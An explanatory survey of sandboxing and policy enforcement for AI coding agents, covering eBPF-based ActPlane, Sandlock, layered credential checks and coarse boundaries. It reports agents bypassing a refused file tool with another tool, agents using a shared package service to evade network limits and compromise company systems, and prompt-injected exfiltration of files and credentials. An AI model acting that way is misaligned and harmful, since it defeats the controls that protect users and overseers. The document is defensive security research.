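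A policy enforced in the kernel can act before or after an operation, depending on where its code runs. Linux can load small programs into the running kernel through a mechanism called eBPF. The kernel first verifies that a program can't crash or hang the machine, which also limits what the program can compute. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) distinguishes security hooks from tracepoints. A program at a security hook runs before a sensitive operation completes and can refuse it, while one at a tracepoint runs after the event and can only record what happened or limit further damage.

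### Checks that belong to a single tool

Li and colleagues compared coding agents with operating systems. Both manage files and programs, control access to them and keep information between sessions. The researchers used standard textbooks to list 116 mechanisms that operating systems use for this work. They found that agents had 11 of these in essentially the same form and lacked 65, most of them protections. Agents had another 26, but their protection depended on the model's cooperation or on a check that didn't cover every route.

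Most of these judgements come from documentation and reasoning about the design, but the researchers tested 25 of the mechanisms on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The tests confirmed 16 of the judgements, added detail to seven and changed two.

Permission checks often apply to a single tool instead of the whole process. One agent's file tool refused a write outside the project, and the agent then made the same change with another tool. No attacker had told it to do this, and it was only trying to finish its task. Checks on network addresses had the same gap. An effect-based rule enforced in a single tool would also have this gap, however well written it was.

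Using a second model to judge actions doesn't fully solve this. When the researchers simulated failures of such a model in two products, the harness blocked the action every time, which is the safe response. But the judging model's input included text that the agent had written, so the agent could influence the judgment. The researchers didn't test whether anyone could exploit this.

### ActPlane: rules from the agent, checks in the kernel

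A check in the kernel covers every local program, but someone first has to express the policy in terms of files, programs and connections. ActPlane lets the agent do this. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, began with the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for coding agents. They found 1,361 policies, which they sorted by what a system would need to observe:

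| What the policy concerns | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only reasoning or communication | Explain your reasoning before making changes | 17% |
| The contents of files | Prefer one kind of variable declaration | 38% |
| A single action | Never push to the main branch | 29% |
| Several actions in relation to each other | Run all tests before committing | 16% |

ActPlane covers the last two groups, 607 policies in total. Even these rarely contain enough detail for the kernel. Across the last three groups, only 26% of the policies named the exact commands, paths or patterns. The agent can often fill in the rest, since it has read the project. For the rule about tests, the process works like this:

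1. The agent finds that this project runs its tests with `go test`.
2. It writes a short rule that stops `git commit` unless `go test` has succeeded since the last change to the source code.
3. ActPlane compiles the rule for an eBPF program in the kernel, which keeps track of source changes and successful tests.
4. If any of the agent's processes tries to commit too early, even from inside a script, the kernel stops it. The harness passes the rule's explanation to the model, which can run the tests and try again.

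ActPlane also attaches labels to processes, files and network addresses, much as Tether labels files. A rule can therefore block a process that has read a password file, and any process it later starts, from making outside connections.

An agent that writes its own restrictions could write weak ones, so ActPlane separates the agent's rules from those that the user or organisation loads before the agent starts. The agent can add restrictions during the task but can't remove or weaken the earlier ones. Zheng and colleagues claim a safety guarantee only for the earlier rules, because a manipulated agent might add no rules at all.

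ActPlane was tested on 190 recorded sessions based on 38 rules. For each rule, two sessions complied and three broke it: directly through a tool call, through a script, or through a file that looked harmless. After a session was replayed, the agent was allowed to continue for up to five steps to test whether it corrected itself.

| System | Where it checks | Violations corrected, of 114 | Compliant sessions handled correctly, of 76 | Correct overall |
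|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model judges each tool call | Harness | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Text patterns | Harness | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| FIDES, which labels data in tool calls | Harness | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | Kernel | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | Kernel | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

Moving the check into the kernel roughly doubled the share of violations detected, from 34–40% to more than 75%. But the agent complied after only 31% of detected violations when it received a generic refusal, compared with 98% when ActPlane explained the rule. The explanation restored some of the meaning that the kernel lacks.

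The explanations may also have done some harm. ActPlane wrongly interfered with 18 compliant sessions when it gave explanations, but with only one when it didn't. Nearly all of the 18 involved rules that were too broad, and an agent is probably more likely to change what it does when a mistaken refusal includes a clear reason.

Detection rose to 95% after the agent that wrote the rules revised them once. But the agent had seen the violations its original rules missed, so this doesn't show how well the revised rules would work on new sessions.

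Zheng and colleagues also ran 361 workplace tasks that required an unsafe action, such as leaking passwords. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of them. With rules generated from the task descriptions, ActPlane stopped 78 of these. The other 28 involved harmful messages, harmful file contents or changes inside a service, which its kernel checks didn't cover. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. The test favoured ActPlane in one respect, because the task descriptions often revealed the danger, unlike a request to run `make test`.

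ActPlane's checks add little time. With 32 rules, replaying an agent's tool calls took 1.9% longer, and building the Linux kernel took 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the overhead was at most 8.4%. No rule was triggered in these runs, so these figures exclude the time an agent spends responding to a refusal. ActPlane requires Linux and a privileged process to load it, so it can't be used on some company laptops.

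Other recent designs combine the same two layers. *AgentKernel* describes a system that evaluates the agent's intent and the sources of its information before a tool starts, then gives the kernel a list of permitted system calls. The system in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) links application events to the operating-system actions that follow. The system in *ContractWarden* (2026) can restrict a process's network access after it reads a protected file, even if the data first passes through another file or process.

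### Sandlock: fixed rules and decisions at run time

ActPlane puts every check in the kernel. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) instead enforces each rule as soon as the information needed to decide it correctly is available.

Some rules are fixed before a program starts, such as which folders it may write to and which network ports it may use. Sandlock passes these to Landlock and seccomp, so the kernel can apply them without involving another program. Other decisions depend on values that exist only while the program runs, such as the address it tries to contact or the arguments of a command it starts. For these, the kernel pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor, an ordinary program outside the sandbox.

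Suppose a program tries to connect to a server:

1. The kernel pauses the call and notifies the supervisor.
2. The supervisor copies the destination address and compares it with the list of permitted addresses.
3. If the address is on the list, the supervisor makes the connection on the program's behalf, using its own copy of the address. Otherwise it refuses.

Without the copy, the program could change the address between the check and the connection. Sandlock refuses any operation it can't decide on without leaving such a gap.

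The policy can also change during a session. `npm install` needs the network to download packages, but the tests that follow may not. The supervisor can detect when the test program starts and withdraw network access. A fixed sandbox would have to allow network access throughout or block the installation.

Wang and Zheng also let users split a task into stages with different permissions. For example, one stage can read private data but has no network access, and it passes its output to a second stage that has network access but can't open the original files. This restricts what each stage can access, but it doesn't check what the first stage passes to the second.

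Their measurements on a six-core laptop processor suggest that the fixed rules cost almost nothing:

| Measurement | Without a sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start a trivial command | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times as long as Sandlock |
| Write requests per second to the Redis database | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
| Network round trip when the supervisor handles each message | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

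The extra 35 microseconds per round trip hardly matter when a request to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second. Sandlock passed ten basic tests of its restrictions, but the researchers didn't test it against an attacker trying to escape.

Sandlock runs without administrator rights but requires Linux 6.12 or later. On older kernels it will not start, whereas Salaün advises Landlock's users to accept partial protection.

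Like YoloFS, Sandlock can stage file changes and discard them, but it can't undo network requests. Wang and Zheng suggest holding outgoing web requests until the user accepts the file changes. That could work for a final upload, but a program that needs the server's reply to continue would get stuck.

### Several enforcement points

Neither design can control what a remote service does with a request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore allows a reference monitor to consist of several enforcement points, as long as together they check every relevant action and nobody can bypass them.

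An incident at OpenAI shows how hard this is. During internal training and evaluation, agents in separate sandboxes couldn't connect to the internet directly, but they could use a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make outside requests for them. The agents used it to communicate with each other and get around the network restrictions, and they eventually compromised systems at OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. According to the paper, this happened because the rule on direct connections didn't cover a service that could act on the agents' behalf.

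A restriction can be lost between steps even when every step includes a check. Wei and Xiong describe a case in which a user allows an assistant to send one summary to Alice. The system turns this permission into a credential for sending mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid, so the restriction to Alice is no longer enforced.

They prove a general result about such chains. Let P(*R*) be the set of effects that a policy *R* permits, and let τ(*R*) be that policy translated into the next layer's vocabulary. If the first layer enforces *R*₁ and the second should enforce *R*₂, the chain permits only effects in P(*R*₁) ∩ P(τ(*R*₂)), those that pass both checks.

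The translation may drop a restriction that the second layer can't express, but it doesn't permit additional actions in any other way. Dropping a restriction can only enlarge the set of permitted effects, so P(*R*₂) ⊆ P(τ(*R*₂)). If the translation drops no restrictions, the two sets are equal and the chain enforces both policies in full.

For example, suppose the harness permits mail to Alice or Bob, and the mail service should permit mail only to Alice. An email must pass both layers, so the agent should be able to email only Alice. But if the service's credentials can't be restricted by recipient, the service will permit mail to anyone, and the agent can email Bob as well.

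The remedy is to send the restriction with the request. Wei and Xiong would attach four items to each message: a label for the data, a fingerprint of the rules that apply, the version of the user's grant, and a sequence number that prevents reuse. Neither MCP nor A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, defines all of these fields. If a message arrives without labels, the receiving layer has to assume the message contains the most sensitive data it could have picked up.

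Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a failure that fits this pattern. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own service to function, so its network filter allowed that address. A malicious file in a user's folder contained instructions and an attacker's access key, and Claude uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The filter was meant to limit Claude to that user's session, but it could only restrict which addresses Claude contacted.

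Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests with the session's own credential. The company couldn't do this check on its servers because requests from Cowork look the same there as requests from any other client. Even when a remote service can determine exactly what a request will do, it may lack the information needed to decide whether to allow it.

### The receipts task, clause by clause

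In Wei and Xiong's expense example, a grant lets an assistant summarise receipts and send the summary to the user's manager. It also lets the assistant look up the manager in the staff directory and lets a second agent review the summary but not send it. The grant expires after 24 hours. The table applies the comparison of layers to each clause to show how the layers could divide enforcement.

| Clause | Harness | Kernel and filesystem | Virtual machine | Mail service |
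|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read only these receipts | For its own tools | For every local program | If it contains no other private files | No |
| Send the summary, not the receipts | Partly, by tracking what the model has read | Only by blocking all outgoing data after a read | No | Partly, by inspecting the message |
| Send it only to the manager | For its own mail tool | No | No | Yes, if the credential names the recipient |
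| Identify the manager only from the directory | Yes, if it does the lookup itself | No | No | No |
| Stop after 24 hours | For new tool calls | Yes, by withdrawing access | Yes, by shutting down | Yes, if the credential expires |
| Let the second agent read but not send | By withholding the mail tool | By blocking network access for its programs | By giving it a machine without network access | By giving it no credential |

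The model's instructions can include all six clauses, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will follow any of them. A shell filter can't enforce the policy if the assistant uses a built-in mail tool instead of the shell.

One of the receipts contains the instruction to send Bob a copy. If the model follows it and uses the mail tool, the harness can read the recipient's address and refuse to send the message. If the model writes a script to send the message instead, the kernel and the virtual machine typically see only an encrypted connection to a permitted mail server. The mail service receives Bob's address, but an ordinary credential lets the user write to anyone.

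Wei and Xiong propose a separate custodian that holds the user's real credentials. For each call, the custodian either issues a temporary credential with the relevant restrictions or makes the call itself, so a script would have no general mail credential. The mail service would still have to support a credential that names Alice.

Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 measurement in which 41% of 7,973 remote MCP servers offered tools without any authentication. These servers can't restrict what a particular user's agent may do, because they don't identify whose agent is calling.

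No layer can fully enforce the second clause. The summary should contain information from the receipts without reproducing them, and distinguishing a summary from a reproduction requires judging the text. A kernel that tracks labels can detect that a message may contain receipt data, but not whether the message is an acceptable summary.

### The case for one coarse boundary

All these checks add code, settings and opportunities for mistakes. A single boundary around the agent is much simpler. The user chooses which folder the agent can open, an administrator lists the network addresses it can reach, and everything else is blocked. Someone can audit that policy in a few minutes.

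A coarse boundary also works without judging intent. In an internal Anthropic exercise, an employee pasted ordinary-looking instructions into Claude Code after a staged phishing email. The instructions included a request to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to an external address. Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 repeated runs. Because the instructions came from the user, checking whether the action matched the user's request would have found nothing wrong. Keeping the credentials outside the sandbox or blocking the external address would have prevented the theft.

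Such a boundary also leaves the user with fewer decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. For Cowork, whose users often can't read shell commands, Anthropic recommends a boundary that is always on. In Cowork's first design, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine and no component outside it could grant an exception, so a tired user couldn't approve one by mistake.

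Coarse boundaries are often built from older, better-tested components. Anthropic found its virtual machines and standard kernel filters dependable, while the network filter it wrote itself failed. ActPlane adds about 5,000 lines of new code and Sandlock about 7,000, and a bug in any of it could weaken the policy.

But developers tend to add openings to a boundary as people use the product. Anthropic moved the part of Cowork that runs the agent out of the virtual machine because the whole product was unusable when the virtual machine failed to start. It also moved local tool servers out, partly because some had to work with programs on the user's computer. The boundary can also hide problems. Companies' security software couldn't inspect the virtual machine, and the logs that administrators can retrieve afterwards don't replace live monitoring.

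If a product can have only one layer, a coarse boundary is probably the best choice, because it limits even failures that nobody predicted. Finer checks are most useful for effects that the task requires inside the boundary or across it. For the receipts task, a virtual machine with one folder and access to one mail server would protect the rest of the user's files, but it wouldn't keep the summary from Bob.
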